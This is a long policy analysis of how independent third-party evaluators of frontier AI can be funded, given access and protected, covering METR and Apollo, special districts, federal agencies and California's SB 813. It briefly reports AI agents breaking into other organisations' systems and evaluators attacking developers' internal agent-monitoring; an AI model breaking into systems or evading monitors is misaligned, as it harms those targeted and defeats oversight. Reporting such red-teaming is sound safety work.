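Finally, the developer reviews the report before publication. According to a METR thread reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company in its pilot study, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers must trust METR on this point, but they know that a review took place and what METR thought of it.

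These terms are better than those METR first worked under. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement METR made about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. METR said that non-disclosure agreements covered everything and that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It asked people not to call that work an audit. Developers have since allowed far more publication, but no law requires them to, so they could legally stop.

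### Does dependence on access change the findings?

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, gave an unusually frank account of this pressure after they investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI supplied more complete records only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps. It then redacted non-public information from their report.

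The two non-profits also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report.

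This is direct evidence for a mild form of the suspected trade-off between infrastructure and independence. The investigators already knew that future access depended on developers' goodwill, so OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone. Their concern was also partly public-spirited, since a report that frightened every developer away from outside review could leave the public worse informed. But readers cannot compare the published wording with what METR and Redwood would have written if they'd had a legal right to future access.

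METR's record also contains evidence against a stronger form of the trade-off, in which evaluators hide bad news to keep their access. In March 2026 METR published new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic kept giving METR work to review, and METR published further assessments of the company's risk reports in May, October and November. However, a developer may not mind this kind of criticism much, because it can fix a vulnerability and take credit for inviting the test. A finding that a profitable model should not be released would be far more expensive, so Anthropic's continued cooperation after March is little evidence of how a developer would respond to such a finding.

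### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment on 12 September, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

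Embedding evaluators in a company would remove some of the limits on short tests before release. They could watch training, talk to staff and see how the company uses its models internally. Apollo Research argued on its blog that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a one-page voluntary accord. The companies' commitments included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could satisfy its wording by hiring a friendly consultant for a narrow review.

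The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly moved on.

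Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. Accenture's team seems to belong in the second group because it is only starting to evaluate Anthropic, so the evaluator with the largest commercial tie to Anthropic may also have the least freedom to publish.

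A developer with no general veto over a report can still control much of it by deciding what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and details of how a company trains or monitors a model may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging its risks. More than 200 researchers signed a letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

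Apollo Research announced its own embedded pilot with OpenAI on 16 November. Under the plan, six evaluators will have access to training, testing and internal use of models for four months. The plan also includes public reports and disclosure of the limits on Apollo's work. Four months is a great improvement on four days, but it also gives evaluators more time to become friendly with the people they assess. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding could make it normal for evaluations to serve developers' purposes first.

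### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees willing to answer its questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

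OpenAI gave a different account. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had confirmed the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The three had sent its safety leadership a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

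The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged misconduct, and a company may have legitimate reasons not to discuss individual employees. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. One of their fears was that OpenAI would abandon outside evaluation, which it has not done so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which its staff and Redwood's attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring, and Apollo's pilot followed in November.

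The dismissals may have affected other employees, whatever the reason for them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from one side of the dispute, but employees who do not know the difference between cooperating with an evaluator and leaking have a reason to say less. A contract for an embedded evaluation could reduce this risk by listing what staff may discuss and protecting those who keep to the list.

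### Shared staff, friends and outlook

Some critics doubt that evaluators can be impartial about companies where their friends work, and METR has disclosed ties that these critics can cite. It rents space in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and it disclosed in one report that people directly involved in the evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". Barnes also came to METR's work from OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who founded the centre where METR began, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

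The usual defence of evaluators who know people at the developers is that nobody else has enough expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private evaluators, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. An evaluator who had never met anyone from a frontier developer might also be easier to mislead about how such companies work.

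The scarcity of experts is a good reason to hire former employees of developers, but it does not justify every tie. METR needs people who understand how developers train models, though it does not obviously need to share a building with developers. Some oversight work also draws on skills from other fields. Bloomfield's earlier experience was in nuclear safety, and an expert from that field could examine whether a developer follows its own safety procedures even if they could not design a test of a model's capabilities.

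Personal ties are harder to manage than financial ones, since a small organisation that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer might have no staff left. Under its recent conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" case by case. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account, although they must still judge how much weight to give them.

A shared outlook could bias findings in either direction. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who think that fear is exaggerated may suspect METR of finding danger too readily, while critics of the industry may suspect it of being lenient toward developers who share its outlook.

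### What Meta's Oversight Board gained from a trust

A developer could try to answer doubts about its influence by founding an oversight body and then giving up control of it. Meta did something like this with its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. A founding member described the result in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026).

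Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's first members, but the Board now recruits its own. The Board's money passes through an independent trust. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, which restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities after the Board overturned the company's decision to remove it. Members also criticise Meta in public, as a founding member did when denouncing its retreat from content moderation.

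These arrangements make it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a single decision, but leave the company in control of larger matters. Meta remains the trust's only contributor, so the Board's long-term future depends on whether the company keeps paying. The Board's recommendations, unlike its rulings on cases, do not bind Meta. The Board can publish an assessment of Meta's responses, which makes a refusal visible but does not prevent it. The founding member, who is not a neutral source, maintains that relying on Meta's money has not compromised the Board, but would prefer an industry-wide fund or another source that does not depend on one company.

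An AI developer could copy the trust and the self-recruitment fairly easily. Access would be harder, because evaluators may need weeks with an unreleased frontier model, its training records and the staff who built it, far more than the Board needs to rule on a post. A trust can pay the evaluators, but only the developer can give them access, so the founding documents would also have to commit the developer to providing it and name someone outside the company who could enforce that commitment.

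## What would an independent special district offer?

Meta can stop refilling the trust that funds its Oversight Board. An independent special district would not depend on a company's goodwill for funding, because state law would let it collect taxes or fees. No one appears to have published a proposal to use this form for AI oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) lists six arrangements common in AI governance proposals, from control by the US government to no oversight at all, and special districts are not among them. The best available guides are the law on special districts and the record of bodies that do other work.

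### How a special district works

Silva and Wintemute's *Government Organization Summary Report* (2026) counts 40,199 special districts in the United States in 2025, about 44 per cent of all local governments and 644 more than in 2022. These US Census Bureau figures exclude school districts and bodies without substantial autonomy. Most special districts can levy property or sales taxes and issue bonds, according to the Census Bureau's *From Municipalities to Special Districts* (2019), and some exist only until they have repaid a debt.

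The details vary by state. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2023) explains the rules in Florida, where the legislature usually creates an independent district by passing a special act. The district's charter must cover its purpose, boundaries, powers to tax and borrow, and method of choosing a board. Florida's cities and counties can pass any local law that does not conflict with state law, but a special district has only the powers that its charter grants or reasonably implies. An AI oversight district under these rules could demand access to a model only if the legislature had given it that power.

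Florida calls a district "dependent" if its board has the same members as the governing body of a single city or county, or if that city or county appoints the whole board, can dismiss its members at will or approves its budget. Most other districts are independent, as are most that cover more than one county. In February 2023 the state listed 1,303 independent districts and 615 dependent ones. "Independent" therefore has a narrow meaning here, and a district still qualifies if the governor appoints its entire board or if one company elects it.

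District boards can be elected or appointed. In most of Florida's water control districts, landowners elect the board and have roughly one vote per acre. An independent district generally needs its voters' approval to levy property taxes. State open-meeting laws, such as California's Brown Act, usually require district boards to deliberate in public, with listed exceptions. Florida's law on annual financial audits applies even to a district whose charter exempts it from financial reporting rules.

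A Florida district's board can vote to dissolve it, although a district created by special act also needs the legislature's agreement. The legislature can also dissolve a district by passing an act, subject to a vote of the district's residents or landowners. A district created by a local government can be dissolved by referendum or by the procedure that created it, and the state can close an inactive district without a vote. Unless a law provides otherwise, the local city or county takes over the dissolved district's property and debts.

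### Air quality and forensic science

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers most of greater Los Angeles, is a close precedent for technical oversight. It issues permits to refineries and factories, inspects them, and charges them fees for their permits and pollution. A refinery that does badly in an inspection must still pay the district, whereas a developer unhappy with an AI evaluator it hired can choose another next time. Local officials from across the region fill most of the seats on the district's board and state leaders appoint the rest, so no single official can replace the whole board.

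The state legislature still has power over the district. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Unhealthy Legislative Fumes* called five state bills "punitive in their intent". The bills would have stripped the district of much of its authority and required legislative approval for all its spending. One would have repealed a rule that made large employers help pay for cuts in vehicle exhaust. The district has also needed the legislature's help to raise money. South Coast AQMD's *Voting District Authorization for Clean Air Legislation* (2019) sought a law that would allow local ballot measures to fund clean air, an option cities and counties already have.

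San Diego's air district had a much weaker claim to independence, because its board consisted of members of the county's Board of Supervisors. A state bill reported by KPBS (2019) proposed an 11-member board instead, with three seats each for the city of San Diego, other cities and the public, and two for the county supervisors. Under Florida's test, the old board would have made the district dependent on the county, even though it was legally a district with its own regulatory job.

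Southern California's air is much cleaner than it was in the 1970s, but state and federal vehicle rules account for much of the change, so the improvement is weak evidence for the district form itself.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has a related legal form, and its work is closer to AI evaluation because it produces technical findings that others use to make decisions. It replaced a crime laboratory run by the Houston police. In 2002 the police closed the old laboratory's DNA section after an outside audit found serious faults in its work. The next year Josiah Sutton left prison after new tests contradicted the DNA evidence that had helped convict him of rape.

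The city created a local government corporation, a public body with its own board, which took over the laboratory's work in 2014. The mayor appoints the board with the city council's approval, and the city still provides most of the money. The change removed the laboratory from the police chain of command but left it dependent on the city, which also runs the police.

The new centre introduced blind testing. Its quality staff prepare realistic mock cases and add them to the normal workload, so analysts do not know when they are being tested. This gives better evidence of quality than a test that analysts can recognise. A police laboratory could adopt the same method, however, so the separation may have helped without being necessary. Blind tests also measure the quality of the work, not whether defendants or jurors trust the laboratory more than they trusted its predecessor.

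### Reedy Creek under Disney

The Reedy Creek Improvement District in Florida is a test of two kinds of capture, because Disney controlled its board first and the governor appointed it later. A court created it as a drainage district in 1966, and the legislature gave it much wider powers the following year. It covered nearly 25,000 acres around the Walt Disney World resort, and Disney owned most of the land.

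Part of Reedy Creek's work amounted to overseeing Disney, though the district was not created for that purpose. It could adopt its own building and safety codes in place of the state's, so it set safety rules for buildings that belonged mostly to Disney. It also supplied utilities and fire protection.

Landowners elected all five board members, which in practice gave Disney control. Members had to own land in the district, so Disney gave each of them five acres that nobody could reach or develop. A contract let the company buy the plot back when the member left.

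In many Florida districts that developers create for new housing, residents gain the board seats as homes sell. At Reedy Creek, however, landowners always kept control, according to the LSE USAPP blog (2022). *Governance Analysis of Reedy Creek Improvement Act* (Kochan, 2023), an expert report for the board that replaced Disney's, noted that the district had fewer than 100 residents and concluded that the arrangement had dangerously relaxed the normal limits on government power.

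Reedy Creek was well funded. For 2022–23 it expected $183 million, almost all from property tax, for its general budget and debt payments. That was about 18 times CAISI's annual allocation. It expected another $219 million from its utilities. Disney had to pay its taxes even if it disliked the board's decisions, but it could elect the board, so it had no need to threaten the district's income. Compulsory payment gives an oversight body little protection if the main payer also chooses its leaders.

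### Reedy Creek under the governor

In March 2022 Disney's chief executive publicly criticised a Florida bill that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Governor Ron DeSantis, who supported the bill, then turned against the company's special district. In *Ron DeSantis Appoints Two New Members*, Faber describes the takeover that followed as "perceived retaliatory action".

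Florida's legislature first passed a law to dissolve every independent district that a special act had created before November 1968, unless the state had since re-established it. The state had 132 active districts that old, but only six, including Reedy Creek, faced dissolution on 1 June 2023. Abolishing Reedy Creek would have been awkward because it had about $1.18 billion in bond debt, which local governments would probably have inherited.

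The Florida Legislature changed course in February 2023 with *Chapter 2023-5* (2023), which kept the district, renamed it the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District and changed how its board was chosen.

| | Before the 2023 law | After the 2023 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | Landowners, mainly Disney | The governor, with the state Senate's approval |
| Who can serve | Owners of land in the district who live in the two counties it covers or nearby | Florida residents with no tie to a theme-park operator in the past three years |
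| Main source of general revenue | Property tax, mostly on Disney's land | Property tax, mostly on Disney's land |
| Who can change the boundaries | The district | The legislature |

The debt had protected the district from abolition, but it didn't protect the board. To limit Disney's influence, the new eligibility rule excluded anyone who had recent ties to a theme-park company or whose relatives did. The governor could still choose all five members, subject to a state Senate vote. WFTV's *District overseeing Disney land names new board chair, members* reported that DeSantis has since made further appointments, including a new chair.

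Opinions of the old arrangement depended heavily on who was assessing it. OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, found the accountability mechanisms generally sufficient in *Central Florida's Reedy Creek Improvement District Has Wide-Ranging Authority* (2004). The new board of the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District was much more critical in the district's *Report on Past Practices of the Reedy Creek Improvement District* (2023). It found that Disney had exercised "near-total governing authority", according to the summary in the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Brings Accountability to the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District* (2024).

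The new board's report also described benefits for district employees as "akin to bribes". BlogMickey's *DeSantis Oversight District Accuses Disney of Bribing Government Employees* (2023) notes that the district's lawyers helped to prepare the report, and that Disney called it neither objective nor credible. The new board had obvious reasons to criticise its predecessor, but the charter's voting rules support the report's central point about Disney's control.

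The evidence about the governor's influence is less direct. DeSantis chose the board after a political quarrel with Disney, which the board would regulate, so the company had good reason to doubt its impartiality. But his control of appointments does not prove that he dictated the board's later decisions. A federal judge dismissed Disney's claim of unlawful retaliation in January 2024, and the company and the district settled their state lawsuits two months later.

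An AI district could avoid the simplest versions of both problems by dividing board appointments among several authorities, as the South Coast air district does. It would also need a rule on ties to developers, although a three-year ban like Florida's would shrink an already small pool of experts. Even with both measures, a hostile legislature could still rewrite the district's charter.

### Few voters pay attention

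An article from ICMA, the association of city and county managers, gives reasons to doubt that local voters can hold special districts to account, as supporters often say they can. In many of the district elections it covered, turnout was in single digits or no vote was held because the candidates were unopposed. In some Texas utility districts, property developers picked the first board, and later elections drew only 2 or 3 per cent of eligible voters.

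According to the article, corruption can also go undetected where auditing is weak, and cities and counties often leave districts alone until the districts run into financial trouble. City and county managers may tend to view rival local bodies unfavourably, and the article's counts are from 2012. Even so, low turnout makes it easier for a small, organised group to win control of a board.

An AI district would probably get more attention than a water district, but much of it would come from developers, journalists and campaigners. Few residents could judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound. If turnout stayed low, a developer or an advocacy group could elect a friendly majority fairly cheaply. Appointing experts instead of electing a board would reduce that risk, but the district would then have a weaker claim to represent local voters.

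Public meetings and published audits would help outsiders check how the district spent its money. They would help less with checking its technical work, for which the district would need to publish its test methods and results. An ICMA paper recommends that districts post their budgets, minutes, votes and conflict-of-interest policies online. An AI district could also list the models it had asked to test and the developers that had refused.

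### What happened to independent federal agencies

Independent federal agencies are the nearest national equivalent to an independent special district. They usually have several commissioners with fixed terms, and for decades Congress could bar the president from dismissing them except for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, in the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor*.

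On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution places executive power in one president, who is responsible for everyone who exercises it and so must be able to dismiss them. The dissenting justices argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

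The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service judged those protections legally precarious in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In a separate decision the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described that ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case.

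*Slaughter* may leave room for a federal body with very limited powers whose leaders are protected from removal by the president. The Court did not rule out that protection for an agency that exercises no executive power. It did not define the limits of executive power, but it did include making binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name. A federal evaluator that only tested models and published the results might therefore qualify for protection. If Congress also let it force developers to hand over models, its case would be much weaker. No court has yet decided this for an AI evaluator, but Congress may have to choose between giving such a body legal power over developers and protecting its leaders from removal.

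Congress has other ways to limit presidential influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. Such rules could stop a partisan majority from misusing an agency's powers, but they could backfire for an evaluator. A president who wanted to block its reports could leave seats empty until it had too few members to approve them. A legal duty to publish by a fixed date would address that danger more directly.

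*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers, so a state could still give a district's board fixed terms and protection from dismissal, within the limits of its own constitution, and let the district demand access to models. This is now the strongest legal argument for choosing a state body over a federal commission. The protection would last only as long as the legislature supported it, as was the case for Reedy Creek's board.

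### Would the form suit frontier AI?

A special district's powers normally stop at its boundary. California is the most promising place for one, since the California Attorney General (2025) counted 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in the state. A district around San Francisco Bay would include the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, developers can train models in data centres outside the district and sell access online. They could also move their headquarters out of the district more easily than an oil company could move a refinery.

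The legislature could reduce this problem by requiring any developer that does business in the state to cooperate with the district. Illinois has taken a similar approach with the audits it will require from 2028. But a statewide duty would make the district's boundary mostly irrelevant. An ordinary state agency could enforce the same duty, so the case for a district would depend on its separate board and income.

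That income would need careful design. A property tax on data centres would raise money only where the buildings stand, and it could make the district reluctant to upset a company that might build another one there. A fee on all large developers in the state would spread the burden. Long-term bonds could pay for a secure building, as they can for roads and pipes, but they are less suitable for AI chips and other computing equipment that becomes outdated in a few years. Reedy Creek's bond payments, for example, run to 2038.

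Secrecy is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that a body with early access to every frontier model would soon produce findings important to national security and become a leading target for spies. A small local government would struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. It also has no right to see classified information, although federal agencies can sponsor security clearances for state and local officials.

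OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites access to classified intelligence as one reason for federal leadership. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in avoiding different rules in each state, but its point about intelligence applies to a district as much as to a company. The district could test models for many dangers on its own, but for work on biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks it would need federal help, which Washington could withdraw.

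Open-meeting laws would also be a problem, because a board could not safely discuss an unpatched vulnerability or a developer's trade secrets in public. The legislature would need to let the board close part of a meeting. A broad exemption would remove much of the openness that makes a district attractive, but a narrower one could allow private discussion of technical details while still requiring the board to vote in public.

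Finally, Congress could override the state law that established the district. It had not passed a general law to do this by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), but the administration had acted without one. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some of them. Privacy campaigners dispute that the president or the FTC can override state laws.

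The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would be a more serious obstacle. Its original text would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. That could prevent a state from giving a district the power to demand an evaluation. In November Trahan proposed exempting state laws that are more protective than the bill. The full text of this version had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

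Under the revised approach, a district's future could depend on who decides whether its rules are "more protective" than federal ones. A developer might argue that a second evaluation duplicates the federal process without making anyone safer. Even the original bill would leave states some freedom over what they buy, so a district could test models for state agencies and make its approval a condition of purchase. That would give developers a reason to cooperate, but companies that didn't want state contracts could ignore the district.

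## Can the state license private evaluators and keep the strengths of both?

A state that created a special district for AI would have to find its own experts, computers and secure rooms. It could instead leave the testing to private organisations and use its authority to decide which ones qualify. In 2026 California and Connecticut adopted versions of this two-level design, Illinois adopted part of it, and members of Congress proposed a national one.

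### How the two levels divide the work

In the two-level design, a public authority sets safety aims and designates private evaluators (the IVOs), which choose and run the tests. In the version the non-profit Fathom campaigns for, companies volunteer for evaluation, and those that pass earn a seal of approval.

Licensing private evaluators is meant to address a weakness in both state and private oversight. Officials would find it harder to silence several private evaluators than a single office such as CAISI, and a licence would give those evaluators the official standing they now lack. A licence does not by itself provide funding or access to models, so its value depends on the accompanying rules about payment and access.

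Kalkar and colleagues describe how such an evaluation could work. The IVO first writes a plan that names the version of the system, its intended use, the test methods and the evidence needed. The designation body checks that the request is proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator settles any dispute over access. After testing, the IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot get a favorable result by withholding documents. The company may respond and fix faults, and the IVO then retests.

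The designation body later inspects a sample of each IVO's work, including random cases, high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated failings gets no new assignments while the body reviews its designation. No American law yet provides for this whole sequence.

### Legal protection in exchange for taking part

If evaluation is voluntary, companies need a reason to take part. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting them from some lawsuits. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm, such as negligence) over customers' misuse of its models.

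Ball wanted the government to authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach works best. He also wanted oversight to cover whole companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and legal definitions of a frontier model soon go out of date.

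Kalkar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They would tie each finding to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and require a new review when either changes. Both positions have merit, because a company's security and internal use of AI call for a company-wide review, while a test of hacking skill applies only to the model tested. But a company-wide certificate that brings legal protection could cover untested products, which is a reason to keep the protection narrow.

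Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, sponsored a bill with much broader protection, California's SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. The first draft, from March 2025, called the private evaluators "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Certification by one of them would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

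*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, showed how far the protection from lawsuits could extend. A company might notice serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars and put the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Ball's proposal would not have had this result, because it excluded self-driving cars and limited the protection to misuse by customers.

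Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. According to the committee's analysis, however, the threat of a negligence suit gives companies an incentive to keep looking for dangers, and a certificate would remove that incentive. The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard. If the standard was poor, they argued, an injured person should be able to say so in court.

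McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed the bill throughout, then objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The difficulty is real, because strong legal protection would attract companies but give them less reason to be careful, while weak protection may attract few companies, or mainly those that expect to pass.

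### How California chose its designating authority

McNerney's bill changed hands several times before it became law.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would designate evaluators | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Certification is a defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care |
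| January 2026 | A new commission set up by the Government Operations Agency | No special provision |
| July 2026 | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a seven-member commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the first draft, the Attorney General had to designate at least one organisation but could not modify that organisation's plan for certifying AI. Applicants had to be independent of the AI industry, but the draft set no threshold for independence and let applicants audit their own. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the necessary technical expertise.

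Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations would qualify, and counted itself among them. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, so developers were not paying for its campaign. But it hoped to fill the official role it was asking the state to create, so it had an institutional interest in weak limits on that role.

The January 2026 draft of SB 813 replaced the Attorney General with a commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By summer the commission had moved to another agency and had seven seats, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The governor would have filled five of them, two with people from businesses that develop or use AI. Encode, an AI policy group, warned that one branch of government would have too much influence, and McNerney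 agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records only that the committee passed the bill after removing "contingency language", a clause that tied it to a separate bill on registering AI auditors. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an amendment later that month deleted the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 30 August.

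The last change both helped and hurt independence. AI businesses lost their two guaranteed votes on who may examine them. But the change also ended the shared appointments that Encode had won, and the governor appoints the agency's head. A future governor who wanted friendlier or harsher evaluators would need to persuade or replace one official instead of a majority of commissioners.

### What the California law requires

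Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must consider when it writes the criteria.

- **Control.** An IVO should have no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates, and should reach its conclusions free of the company's control.
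- **Money.** An IVO may take payment from the company at reasonable market rates, but no part of the payment may depend on the result.
- **Conflicts of interest.** An IVO should identify and manage conflicts, and the agency's suspension procedures must cover conflicts that impair independence.
- **Competence.** An IVO should have staff with enough technical expertise and be able to explain the measures behind its assessment of risk.

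These criteria would exclude a developer's subsidiary and an evaluator paid only for favorable findings, but they might not exclude a consultancy that sells other services to the developer, since "managing" a conflict can mean disclosing it. The agency could adopt a stricter rule, such as banning evaluators from selling other services to a company they are assessing. Before it settles the criteria, the law requires it to hold working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

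The scheme is almost entirely voluntary for developers. Under the law, no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. IVOs also get no right to see a model, so they will have to negotiate access, as METR and Apollo Research do now. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

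IVOs also have limited duties to the public. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The law does not require the annual report to include the results of any assessment, so Californians may not learn what an IVO found.

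The law also departs from the two-level design as it is usually described, in which the state sets the safety aims. The July draft would have created two sets of public standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for advanced safety. Under the enacted version, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the IVO is competent and independent. The agency must consider existing standards but need not decide how much risk is acceptable. Two designated IVOs could therefore assess the same model by different measures and disagree about whether it was safe without either breaking the rules.

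### Other states and Congress

The other measures differ most in whether developers can refuse.

| Measure | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Must developers take part? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Law from 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | No | Signed 2 June 2026 |
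| Illinois SB 315 | No licensing authority; developers hire auditors who meet the law's conditions | Yes, once a year if revenue exceeds $500 million | Signed July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year for very large frontier developers | House bill, not enacted |

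Connecticut's law is the closest to Fathom's idea. The governor has signed a broad consumer-protection act (LegiScan, *CT HB05222*, 2026), one section of which creates a pilot programme for IVOs. The state sets standards for reducing risk and preventing harm, and approved IVOs check AI products against them. A company whose product passes can use the result as supporting evidence in private lawsuits. A research institute at the University of Connecticut must evaluate the programme, according to the legislature's research office (OLR, 2026), and will recommend whether to make it permanent. The evaluation could produce the first real evidence on whether companies volunteer.

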